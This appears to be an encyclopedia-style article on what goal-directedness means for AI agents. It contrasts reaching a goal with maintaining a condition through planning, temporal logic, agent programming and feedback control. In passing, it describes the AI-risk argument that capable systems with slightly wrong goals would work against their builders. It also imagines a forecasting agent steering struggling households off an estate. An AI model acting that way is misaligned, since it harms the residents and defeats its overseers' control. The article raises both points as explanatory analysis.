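# Goal-directed and condition-maintaining action in models of AI agents

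## Agents, purposes and three meanings of "goal-directed"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), in its section *1.5 Agent Design Space*, applies the term to everything from thermostats to companies. A purposeful agent is one whose behaviour is well explained by something it is trying to reach, keep, improve or do well. Researchers tend to call such an agent "goal-directed", and very often the goal they have in mind is a destination, such as the exit of a maze. Many purposes have no destination. Someone who keeps a garden, for example, acts with a purpose but never reaches a point where the work is finished. Planners, control theorists, philosophers and AI safety researchers model purposes of this kind in different ways, and they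 disagree about whether one model can cover them all.

### A parcel and a housing estate

One imaginary agent is a robot that must deliver a parcel to a fourth-floor flat. Another is a software agent that looks after the wellbeing of the 200 households on a housing estate. It can book repairs, message residents, ask a caretaker to visit someone, and spend a small budget.

The robot is finished when the parcel is in the flat. It has an *end-state goal*, which agent programmers call an achievement goal. In *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) describe a software agent adopting such a goal to bring about a particular state and dropping it once that state holds. The estate agent has a *maintained condition* (a maintenance goal, to programmers), which is something to keep true or to restore when it fails. If all 200 households are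 warm, safe and on speaking terms with their neighbours on Tuesday, the agent still has to keep them that way on Wednesday. The job can end, for example if the landlord sells the estate. Harland and colleagues allow for this by giving every maintenance goal a "success condition", but they explain that the phrase is a bit misleading, because when the condition comes true the goal has only stopped being relevant and the agent has not accomplished an objective.

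Failure is different too. If the robot drops the parcel down the lift shaft, it has failed for good. If the boiler in one block of the estate breaks down on a January evening, it is much less clear that the agent managing the estate's heating has failed. The textbook defines a maintenance goal as a proposition that must be true in every state the agent passes through, so by that definition one cold evening is a failure. Harland and colleagues expect the condition to lapse now and then, and require the agent to act to restore it each time. On their view, the agent fails outright only if, for instance, it cannot get the heating back.

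When all is well, the robot does nothing and its owner can switch it off, while the estate agent keeps watching. Harland and colleagues give maintenance goals, but not achievement goals, a "monitoring" stage for this, during which the agent may also act early if it predicts trouble. In their example, a Mars rover must always have enough charge to get back to its base, so it may cut down its activity well before the battery runs low. In the textbook's example, the part of a legged robot that keeps it upright cannot stop once the robot is stable, because the robot would fall over.

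### The vocabulary of decisions

In the theory of agents, a *state* is a way the world could be at one moment, described in as much detail as the task needs. The textbook's thermostat example has six states, because the heater can be off or heating while the room is cold, comfortable or hot. This is enough detail to determine what the thermostat should do. An *action* is something the agent can do that may change the state, such as taking the lift to the fourth floor.

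A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, whereas a plan is a list of steps to carry out in order. Nau (2007), in *Current Trends in Automated Planning*, illustrates the difference with a crane that loads a container onto a robot cart. The plan lists the steps (take, move, load, move), while the policy pairs each state with a step. If the cart rolls back to where it came from, an agent with only the plan carries on with the next step, but an agent with a policy looks up what to do in the current state. The parcel robot could perhaps get by with a plan, but nobody could write a complete one for the estate agent, because the list of steps would never end.

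A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions. Suppose every household on the estate is well throughout one year, but in another year the heating is off from January until an engineer repairs it in December. The estate may be in the same state on both New Year's Eves, but the histories of the two years are very different.

*Reward* is a number that the agent's designer attaches to each step. The robot might get 1 for the step on which it delivers the parcel and 0 for every other step. The estate agent might get, each week, the share of households that are well, so that 190 out of 200 gives 0.95. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, so the robot does better by delivering sooner. Discounting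 also lets the estate agent compare totals that would otherwise be infinite. With the same γ, a reward of 0.95 every week for ever adds up to 0.95/(1 − 0.9), or 9.5. But a γ of 0.9 per week also shrinks a reward one year away to less than half a percent of its value, so the choice of γ largely determines how much next winter matters to what the agent does today.

A *utility function* gives each outcome or history a number, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome or history. Suppose nobody answers the door of the flat. Leaving the parcel with a neighbour has a 70% chance of getting it to the recipient (utility 10) and a 30% chance of losing it (utility 0), so its expected utility is 7. Taking the parcel back to the depot for another try tomorrow has a certain utility of 6. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore leaves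 the parcel with the neighbour.

A utility function over states can express fewer preferences than one over histories. A utility function over the state on New Year's Eve has to give the warm year and the cold year the same number. One over histories can prefer the warm year, but it can also prefer just about anything else. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah finds expected utility theory not very interesting when the outcomes are whole histories of the universe, and more interesting when they are snapshots of it. He adds that snapshots cannot capture everything people care about, and the warmth of the estate during the year is one example.

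### Regulated by feedback

The oldest of the three meanings of "goal-directed" comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep purpose as a scientific concept without implying that future events cause earlier ones. They explained purpose by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's position and its goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, is not towards any particular final condition.

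Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, define a goal more broadly, as a state of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain despite disturbances. They distinguish this from mere stability. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without doing any work, whereas a heating system has to burn fuel to hold a temperature that would otherwise drift. The goal can also be a range. Human body temperature, for example, has to stay between roughly 35 and 40°C.

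The estate agent is goal-directed in this sense. It learns that eleven flats are cold, sends an engineer, and stops when the radiators are warm again. Without the agent, the estate would get worse. The 1943 wording fits the agent badly, since the estate has no more of a "final condition" than the clock does. But the agent uses the mechanism that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe, control by the margin of error, and it seems fairer to judge by the mechanism than by the wording. In practice, feedback also needs a signal. A resident who is miserable and says nothing produces no error to correct, so the agent regulates only what it can observe of wellbeing.

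The parcel robot may fail this test. If it follows a fixed route with its sensors off, its movement has a goal, but no feedback from the goal guides it. The same is true of the snake in the 1943 paper, which strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement on the way.

### Aimed at a state that ends the task

In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, the word has a much narrower meaning. Nau lists the assumptions that define the field. One is that a goal can only be a state, or a set of states, to end up in. This excludes states to avoid, constraints on what happens along the way, and utility functions. Another is that the world is static, meaning that it stays as it is until the agent acts.

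The robot fits this description well, apart from minor outside events such as a neighbour holding the lift. The estate agent does not fit it at all, because neither assumption holds for it. In a static world, a true condition stays true unless the agent changes it, so keeping it true takes no work. If all 200 households are well at the start, the initial state is already a goal state, and the empty plan, doing nothing, is a correct solution. But on an actual estate, pipes freeze and people fall ill whether or not the agent does anything.

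Adding a date to the planner's goal doesn't constrain what happens before that date. If the goal is "every household is well on 31 December", any sequence of actions that ends in that state solves the problem, including one that leaves people in the cold until the middle of the month. To rule that out, the designer has to constrain the days in between, which the classical framework gives no way to do. Nau writes that the framework's assumptions exclude most problems of practical interest, and he names keeping a system away from certain states as one of the objectives that planners may have in a more general setting.

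Researchers still use the narrow meaning when they test language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls, one square at a time, towards a goal square. In their main tests, a run succeeded if the model reached that square within one and a half times the length of the shortest path. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can reach a goal, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had to stay on the square while something kept pushing it off.

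### Choosing by expected outcomes

Writers on AI risk use the term in a different sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, glosses it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Such an agent is an *outcome optimiser*, which chooses actions by their expected outcomes. These writers are interested in such agents because of an argument that Shah sets out in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. It holds that very intelligent systems will be able to make long-term plans for their goals, and that if the goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against the people who built them. The argument depends on long-term planning. A thermostat with the wrong setting makes a room stuffy, but it does not plan against whoever tries to correct it.

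The textbook describes a planner that looks ahead only until it reaches its destination. So having an end-state goal does not make the parcel robot an outcome optimiser in the worrying, long-term sense.

Whether the agent managing the housing estate is an outcome optimiser depends on how its designers built it. It is one if it predicts, for every action open to it, how well the estate will be doing over the next twenty years, and takes the action with the best forecast. If it instead follows rules, such as calling the engineer when a lift stops and sending the caretaker when a resident living alone has not been in touch for a week, it maintains the condition without forecasting anything. In an ordinary week, agents of the two kinds may well make the same phone calls. They act differently when the action with the best forecast is not in the rules, such as steering households that are likely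 to struggle towards another estate.

An observer who sees only the phone calls would have trouble telling the agent that follows rules from the one that uses forecasts, and existing measures of goal-directedness do not obviously help. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes that an agent is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse in a maze that keeps turning towards the cheese scores high for cheese, and one that wanders at random scores zero. By this measure, the agent with the rules might score nearly as high for the estate's wellbeing as the one with the forecasts. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. If random action would keep 100 households well, full use of the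 agent's capabilities would keep 180 well, and the agent keeps 160 well, then it scores (160 − 100)/(180 − 100), or 0.75. This score measures how much of its ability the agent uses, but does not show whether it works by rules or forecasts.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that any objective measure is possible. Some of their cases are less damaging than they look. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, every path is equally good, so wandering is as optimal as anything else. But as they acknowledge, the 2024 measure gives a score of zero whenever the agent cannot affect the utility in question. This is awkward for an agent that maintains a condition. In a month when the estate would have been fine anyway, there is nothing in the agent's behaviour to measure, and its purpose can show only when something disturbs the estate.

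Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, an agent that tries to keep households well and one that tries to keep complaints down will do the same things until someone is unwell and does not complain. Arghal and colleagues respond to the limits of behavioural tests by also examining what the model's internal activations encode about its position, its goal and its next moves.

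### What the estate agent leaves open

So the estate agent is goal-directed if the term means regulating by feedback, but not if it means aiming at a state that ends the task. If it means choosing by expected outcomes, the agent may or may not be goal-directed. Two questions would remain even if everyone said which meaning they intended.

Maintaining a condition can be seen as a kind of goal pursuit or as an alternative to it. In Harland and colleagues' model, the agent adopts an ordinary achievement goal each time the condition lapses, so maintenance looks like a series of achievement goals with monitoring in between. A utility function over histories can also give a high score to those in which an estate is well kept, so an agent that looks after the estate can be described as a utility maximiser, though the debate over coherence arguments is about whether such a description has any content.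 However, monitoring is a substantial part of maintenance, and none of the individual achievement goals explains why the agent should adopt the next one.

The other question is why it matters whether maintaining a condition really differs from pursuing a goal. If it doesn't, the argument about long-term plans and slightly wrong goals should apply to the estate agent much as it does to any other capable system, and a model that is good at reaching goal squares should be reasonably good at keeping an estate in order. If it does, neither conclusion follows without further argument, and a designer might have a reason to prefer agents that maintain conditions.

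## Reaching, maintaining and improving defined exactly

Whether maintaining a condition is a kind of goal pursuit depends partly on what each requires of a history. Linear temporal logic, a notation computer scientists use for conditions that hold over time, makes these requirements exact. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic and treats a history as a sequence of moments with a first moment and no last one. For any condition φ, F φ is true at a moment if φ is true then or at some later moment. G φ is true at a moment if φ is true then and at every later moment. Many papers draw F as a diamond and G as a square.

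### Four formulas

Let φ be "all 200 households on the estate are warm". *Reaching* is F φ, which means that φ is true at some point, even if only for one evening. *Strict maintaining* is G φ, which means that φ is always true, so a single cold evening makes it false. *Settling* is F G φ, which means that from some moment on φ stays true. A new heating system settles if it malfunctions for a month and then never fails again. *Restoring* is G(not φ → F φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it later becomes true.

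The formula for restoring is equivalent to the shorter G F φ, which means that F φ is true at every moment. The restoring formula guarantees F φ whenever φ is false, and F φ is also true whenever φ is true, because F counts the present moment. Conversely, if F φ is true at every moment, then it is true whenever φ is false, as the restoring formula requires.

Strict maintaining implies settling, settling implies restoring, and restoring implies reaching. The converse of each implication is false. For example, heating that breaks every January and works again every February restores the condition without settling.

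The short form of restoring, G F φ, also allows lapses of any length, as long as each one ends. Suppose the estate has single warm days separated by cold spells that last one day, then two, then four, doubling each time. The tenth cold spell lasts 512 days, but G F φ is still true because every spell ends. A useful version needs a deadline. If F≤k φ means that φ is true now or within the next k steps, then G(not φ → F≤k φ) limits every lapse to k steps. With k = 0, this is strict maintaining. With k = 2 and one reading a day, the estate may be cold for at most two days at a time.

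The deadline limits the length of each lapse but not the number of lapses. An estate that is warm one day in three passes with k = 2. A landlord who objects to that must also cap the total, for example at five cold days in any ninety.

### What a finite record can settle

Anyone checking on an agent has only a finite record of what has happened so far. Such a record can confirm F φ, because once φ has been true nothing later can change that, but it can never refute F φ, because φ may still come true. It can refute G φ by showing a single time when φ was false, but it can never confirm G φ, because φ may still become false. It can neither confirm nor refute G F φ or F G φ, because whatever has happened so far, φ may always be true from now on or may never be true again.

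Computer scientists call G φ a *safety* property, because every violation happens at a definite point and no continuation can repair it. F φ, F G φ and G F φ are *liveness* properties, because any finite record has some continuation that makes the formula true. Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later gave them general definitions. A deadline turns restoring into a safety property, because k + 1 bad readings in a row refute it. This makes a deadline useful in practice, since without one no finite record could show that the agent had failed.

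For example, a rover with a fuel floor of 20 reports its fuel six times, as 50, 35, 15, 60, 45 and 30. Here φ is "the fuel is at least 20", which is true at every reading except the third.

| Aim | Formula | If more readings follow | If the sixth reading is the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | F φ | True since the first reading | True |
| Strict maintaining | G φ | False since the third reading | False |
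| Settling | F G φ | Open | True |
| Restoring | G F φ | Open | True |
| Restoring within one step | G(not φ → F≤1 φ) | Open, but two low readings in a row would refute it | True |

Reaching is trivial here, because the rover has enough fuel before it does anything. A target of 60 would not have been reached until the fourth reading. The last three readings do not show that the rover has settled, because the fuel is dropping by 15 at each step and, without a refill, the next reading will be 15. Even that reading would not refute F G φ, because the rover might settle later.

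In practice an observer also knows something about rovers. If a rover with an empty tank can neither move nor refuel, then a reading of 0 does rule out recovery. The record refutes G F φ only when combined with this knowledge.

### What a time limit changes

Suppose now that the mission ends with the sixth reading. No moment follows the last one, so F φ and G φ are each true there exactly when φ is. Restoring requires F φ at every moment, including the last, so φ has to be true at the end. Conversely, if φ is true at the end, F φ is true at every moment. So over a mission with a fixed end, restoring without a deadline is the same as having enough fuel at the last reading, and by a similar argument so is settling. The time limit turns both into reaching, and a rover satisfies both even if it stays below the floor until it refuels just before the last reading.

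Strict maintaining avoids this collapse because it still constrains every reading. But a designer can rewrite it as reaching by adding memory to the state. The rover carries a flag that permanently flips the first time the fuel falls below 20, and its goal is to reach the last reading with the flag unflipped. A similar flag fixes the planner's goal of having every household well on 31 December, which on its own permits a cold autumn. For restoring within k steps, the state also needs a counter of consecutive bad readings.

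So maintenance with a fixed end is a kind of reaching, provided that the state records enough of the past. When maintenance has no end, the flag doesn't help, because there is no last reading and hence no state in which the task is complete.

### Goals in agent programs

Much agent programming uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a program has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) tried to cover the field's many types of goal with one definition. They define a goal as a mental attitude that represents the histories an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. An achievement goal represents the histories in which F φ is true (φ holds at some point), and a maintenance goal represents those in which G φ is true (φ always holds). They say that any property of histories can in principle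 be a goal, so on their account maintaining is one kind of goal pursuit among others.

Achievement and maintenance goals also behave differently when the program runs. In their model, a goal is either suspended or active, and the agent makes and executes plans only for active goals. The agent drops an achievement goal once it believes that the condition is true or unreachable, but it only suspends a maintenance goal while φ is true, and activates it again when φ is false. A programmer who wants the maintenance to end has to add a separate stopping condition. Somewhat oddly, the agent cannot drop a suspended goal, so if the stopping condition becomes true while φ is true, the agent has to activate the goal before dropping it.

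This mechanism implements restoring. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain that strict maintaining is harder because the agent may have to refrain from actions that would break the condition, which simple rules for activating a goal cannot easily represent. The rules also test the agent's beliefs, so if the fuel gauge sticks at 60, the goal stays suspended while the tank empties.

Braubach and Pokahr argue in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* that the 2008 definition is too restrictive. One objection is that "preferred progressions" does not suit goals of avoiding something, where doing nothing may be better than any available action. This seems weak, since an agent can prefer a history in which it does nothing. Their objection about effort matters more for maintenance. They argue that an agent can have a goal while it just waits. An agent that looks after a trouble-free estate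 may wait for months. The 2008 paper partly covers this case by counting a suspended goal as one the agent puts effort into, because the goal becomes active as soon as it needs to be. This is reasonable, but it makes "effort" mean something closer to readiness.

### Reacting and predicting

An agent maintains a condition *reactively* if it repairs a lapse after it happens, and *proactively* if it predicts a lapse and acts before it happens. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) developed methods of both kinds in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared those methods with their own in the same simulated Mars rover scenario.

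The rover moves on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, visits up to 15 randomly chosen cells, and recharges at a depot in the centre. Its battery holds 40 units and each move uses one. The reactive rover's condition is that the battery is above 20. No cell is more than about 20 moves from the depot, so this threshold is safe anywhere on the grid. The proactive rover's condition is that the battery exceeds the number of moves back to the depot, so the battery can run much lower when the rover is near the depot.

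Every method got the rover to all its destinations, so Wu and colleagues compared how much battery each one used. Of the two methods from 2006, the proactive one, which relies on prediction, used less than the reactive one. The same was true of the two versions of their own scheduler, which simulates many possible sequences of steps before choosing one. Even the scheduler's reactive version used less battery than the proactive method from 2006, partly because the scheduler can combine steps that serve several destinations.

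The reactive rover never lets its battery run out. It reacts when the battery falls to 20, so by restoring "above 20" it strictly maintains "above 0". Whether an agent is restoring or strictly maintaining can therefore depend on the condition considered. Wu and colleagues note that a reactive condition typically has to be more conservative. This works for quantities that run down gradually, but not for a lift that stops without warning, because the agent has no margin in which to react.

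Their scheduler also has the rover wait when it has no destinations left and no condition has lapsed, on the grounds that waiting is the best way to keep things as they are. That is true of a battery that drains only when the rover moves, but not of a housing estate in winter, where conditions can worsen while the agent waits.

### Owing maintenance to someone else

In *Maintenance commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) study promises to maintain a condition for another agent. They reject "always φ" as the content of such a promise. A gardener who promises to keep a lawn green does not break the promise the first time the lawn turns brown, if he treats it and it recovers.

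A maintenance commitment in their sense has a debtor, who makes the promise, and a creditor, who receives it. It also has four conditions: one that brings it into force, one to be maintained, one that discharges it and one that counts as failure. In the lawn example, the gardener promises the owner that once they have agreed a contract, he will keep the lawn green until the contract expires. The commitment fails if the lawn dies. An agent may terminate its own maintenance goal at any time. But if the gardener cancels once the contract is in force, he violates the commitment, and only the owner can release him from it.

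Unlike G F φ, the failure condition defines a moment at which restoring has failed. An agent in this model can believe that a dead lawn will never be green again, so it doesn't have to wait for ever to conclude that restoring has failed. But a lawn that is brown and alive does not violate the commitment. Telang and colleagues assume that a maintenance goal does not remain in need of repair indefinitely, but they set no deadline for the repair. Their rules also count the commitment as satisfied when the contract expires, so if the lawn turns brown in May and is still brown when the contract ends in September, the gardener has technically kept his promise. The owner could prevent this by setting a deadline through a stricter failure condition, such as "brown for 14 days running".

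### Three kinds of improvement

"Make the estate better" could mean at least three things. Let q be the number of households that are well in a given month.

*Raise it to level L* is F(q ≥ L). This is reaching, and the work is over once q gets there.

*Never let it fall* means that in every month, next month's q is at least as high as this month's. This is strict maintaining applied to a relation between neighbouring months instead of to a single state, so one drop violates it. Although it is a kind of improvement, it doesn't require q to rise, and an estate whose q stays at 150 forever satisfies it.

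*As high as possible* is a ranking of histories, not a formula that each history makes true or false. Someone has to decide whether to rank them by the total, the final month or something else.

The three can conflict. Suppose a cautious plan gives q values of 150, 155, 160 and 165 over four months, and a bold plan gives 150, 190, 180 and 185. With L = 180, only the bold plan reaches the level, but it lets q fall in the third month, which the cautious plan never does. The bold plan ranks higher by total, 705 to 630.

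One could try to define open-ended improvement by requiring q to rise every month. On an estate of 200 households, if q starts at 150, it can do this for at most 50 months. Where the number of steps has no such limit, a quantity can rise forever and still gain only a limited amount in total. For example, a score that goes 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on, halving its distance to 100 each time, never reaches 100.

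An aim to improve that names no final level is best understood as a ranking. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, deny that optimisation or general improvement is a goal "in a narrow sense", because it specifies no particular value and has no definite end. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, calls "preferences to optimize" goals, alongside achievement and maintenance goals, but agrees that they never indicate when the agent has satisfied them. They disagree mostly about the word "goal". Maintaining a condition can meet one of Rolf and Asada's two criteria without the other. Keeping a room at 20°C, for example, specifies a value but has no end.

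Someone could defend the wider usage by saying that the goal is to bring about one of the best possible histories. This turns the ranking into a yes-or-no condition, but discards most of the information it contains. If the best possible total is 705, totals of 704 and 0 count equally as failures.

Rolf and Asada also argue, somewhat surprisingly given their narrow view, that any reward function can be rewritten in terms of goals. In the rewritten form, each situation has a hidden target, and the reward is higher the closer the action's outcome comes to it, with extra terms that depend only on the situation or only on the action. This is compatible with what they say about improvement, because the rewriting does not give improvement the end it lacks. The target can change with the situation, and hitting it does not finish anything.

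### Hard cases

Keeping a patient alive until surgery looks like maintenance with an end point. In temporal logic, "φ until ψ" means that ψ comes true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before that. If φ is "the patient is alive" and ψ is "surgery begins", a finite record can confirm the formula (surgery begins) or refute it (the patient dies first). A formula for restoring φ after a lapse would be wrong here, because a patient who dies does not come back. The until formula also requires surgery to begin, so a nurse who keeps the patient alive for years has not succeeded if no surgeon ever turns up. A fairer aim for the nurse is that the patient stays alive for as long as surgery has not begun, whether or not it ever does. Agent programmers now support mixed aims of this general kind. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan (2024) describe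 agents whose goals combine states to reach with conditions to keep.

Holding a record is harder to classify. When a runner sets a record, that is reaching, and it stays true for ever that she once held it. Continuing to hold it is a maintained condition, but an unusual one, because she can do nothing to protect it directly. She loses the record when somebody else runs faster, and to regain it she has to run faster still. Each restoration is a new reaching task at a higher level, so maintaining this condition among good rivals forces her to improve. If she has retired, she can only hope that nobody beats her time. Braubach and Pokahr would call that an interest goal, their term for something an agent wants but does not expect to be able to help bring about, such as a win for its football team.

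Staying married involves at least two conditions, being legally married and being on good terms. The legal condition persists until somebody acts to end it, so doing nothing keeps it true, much as in a static planning problem. It also calls for strict maintaining, because a couple who keep divorcing and remarrying satisfy G F φ for "married" but have not stayed married. Good terms usually lapse and recover, so restoring is the better formula for them, with a deadline that most couples leave unspecified. Being good to one's husband or wife may not be a condition at all, since it looks more like what Aristotle would call an activity, with its end in itself.

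## Feedback regulation around a set point

A formula such as G F φ defines what counts as repeatedly restoring a condition, but not how an agent can do it. The oldest method is negative feedback. A regulator measures a quantity, compares it with a *set point* (the value the quantity should stay near), acts to reduce the difference, and repeats. The feedback is negative because the action opposes the deviation. Positive feedback increases the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder and louder.

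A simple thermostat with a set point of 20°C might switch the boiler on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The room's temperature then drifts within a *tolerance band*, the range that counts as acceptable. The thermostat needs no information about why the room is cold. An open window, a frosty night and a badly fitted door all produce the same low reading, and switching on the boiler warms the room in each case.

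### A regulator that settles at the wrong temperature

Many regulators vary the strength of their response instead of switching it on and off. A *proportional* regulator corrects in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the set point and the reading. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to language-model agents, gives this rule as u = K(r − y), where u is the correction, r is the set point, y is the reading, and K (the gain) determines how strongly the regulator reacts.

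Suppose a flat loses 2 degrees an hour, and a proportional regulator with gain k and a set point of 20 heats it. If x(t) is the temperature after t hours, then

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(20 − x(t)) − 2.

With k = 0.5 and x(0) = 20, the temperature falls to 18, 17, 16.5 and 16.25, and it settles at 16. At 20 degrees the error is zero, so the regulator adds no heat and the flat cools. The regulator adds half the error each hour, so it replaces the 2 degrees lost each hour only when the error is 4. Because the flat always loses heat and this regulator heats only in response to an error, a permanent error remains even when it works correctly. Engineers call that error an *offset*.

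With a gain of k, the temperature stops changing when k(20 − x) = 2, so the resting temperature is 20 − 2/k. A higher gain makes the offset smaller, but it can also make the regulator unstable. Substituting the resting temperature into the equation shows that each hour multiplies the flat's distance from that temperature by 1 − k. The distance shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2.

| k | Resting temperature | Readings from x(0) = 20 | Result |
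|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 20, 18, 17, 16.5, 16.25 | Settles smoothly |
| 1 | 18 | 20, 18, 18, 18, 18 | Settles at once |
| 1.5 | 18.67 | 20, 18, 19, 18.5, 18.75 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 19 | 20, 18, 20, 18, 20 | Swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 19.2 | 20, 18, 21, 16.5, 23.25 | Swings grow |

The last row assumes that the regulator can cool as well as heat. Since k must be below 2, any proportional regulator leaves this flat with an offset of more than 1 degree from its set point.

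In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues described how feedback can cause growing swings. In their example, a machine steers towards a moving light, overshoots, gets a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further the other way. They compared the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, who can sit still but spills a glass of water while lifting it to his mouth because his hand swings more and more widely. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

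An *integral* term removes the offset. The regulator keeps a running total S of the errors, counting errors above the set point as negative, and adds m times S to its correction. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so the temperature can settle only at the set point. There, m times S supplies exactly the 2 degrees an hour that the flat loses. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the readings are about 20, 18, 17.4, 17.6, 18.2, 18.9, 19.4 and 19.8. The temperature then rises slightly above 20 before settling at 20, with S at 10. For the temperature to settle, k must still lie between 0 and 2, and m must lie between 0 and 4 − 2k.

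The integral term affects whether the regulator maintains a condition. Let φ be "the flat is at 18 degrees or more". With k = 0.5 and no integral term, φ is true for the first two readings and never again, so the regulator does not satisfy even the weakest formula for restoring. With the integral term, φ is false for two readings and true from then on, so the regulator settles. However, the integral term relies on a running total of past errors. If the boiler is out of order for a day, the total grows all day, and the flat overheats once the boiler works again.

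### Purpose as control by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by repeatedly dividing behaviour in two. Active behaviour uses energy from the object itself, while passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, does not. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it uses feedback from the goal along the way. This feedback may or may not involve prediction. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction because it runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba just follows a source wherever it goes.

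The paper's examples are mostly about catching or hitting something, which may reflect its origins. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. In such cases, the goal is an object that sends out signals. A room temperature of 20 degrees can't send signals before the room reaches it, so a thermostat takes its signal from the actual temperature and compares it with a stored number. The mechanism therefore works for maintained conditions only if the goal can be a stored reference instead of an object in the world.

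The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out, for instance, that the paper's definition of behaviour as any change relative to the surroundings applies to a motionless object with things moving around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, lists his other targets, including their claim that a system may reach a final condition.

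A more lasting objection is that the cybernetic approach attributes purposes to systems that have none. Later theorists of this school counted a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is *plastic*, meaning that it can reach the goal state from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning that it adjusts when something pushes it off course. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the behaviour of a marble in a bowl is both. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another. Bedau answers with a pendulum hanging from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, so the pendulum meets Nagel's condition on its most straightforward reading, but it has no more purpose than an ordinary pendulum. Bedau concludes that a definition of goals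 has to mention value.

Tugby's *Teleology* describes two responses to the marble case. One accepts that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, since it returns to the bottom only from within the bowl. The other requires a feedback mechanism, which the marble lacks, in which something like a sensor detects a quantity and the output changes in response. The 1943 paper already excludes the marble because it uses no energy of its own when it rolls back down. But Tugby also notes that by 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed willing to call a magnetic compass goal-directed, so they may not have wanted the stricter requirement.

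The regulator with k = 0.5 shows why the mechanism matters. If somebody heats the flat to 19 degrees or cools it to 14, it returns to 16, so by the tests of plasticity and persistence the regulator's goal is 16. Bedau similarly objects that these tests assign the wrong goals to malfunctioning systems. The 1943 definition correctly identifies the goal as 20, the value from which the regulator measures its error. It also allows for goals that a system never achieves. Tugby considers such goals a serious problem for theories based on patterns of successful behaviour.

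However, the paper presents its method as one that looks only at inputs and outputs, not internal structure. An observer who only pushes the temperature up and down cannot tell that the set point is 20. To find it, the observer would have to change the rate of heat loss. If the flat stopped losing heat, for example, it would settle at 20. The definition works best when one knows how the regulator is built, but the method was meant to avoid relying on that knowledge.

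### Essential variables and requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, asked what a regulator needs to succeed. He started from *essential variables*, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for a system to survive. The regulator keeps disturbances from pushing these variables outside their limits.

His *law of requisite variety* sets a minimum on the responses it needs. On the Principia Cybernetica Web, *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the essential variables end up with two different values, so at least one of the values is wrong. To block every disturbance, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The variety V of a set is the logarithm of its size, and the law is

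V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where E stands for the values of the essential variables, D for the disturbances and R for the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs.

For example, suppose the heating on a housing estate can fail in eight ways and the agent in charge has four responses. Using base-2 logarithms, V(D) is 3 and V(R) is 2. Without buffering, V(E) is at least 1, so the flats will end up in at least two distinguishable conditions, and the agent cannot get the right one every time. The landlord can give the agent more responses, such as a second contractor, or insulate the flats well enough that the eight faults have only four distinct effects indoors, which makes K equal to 1.

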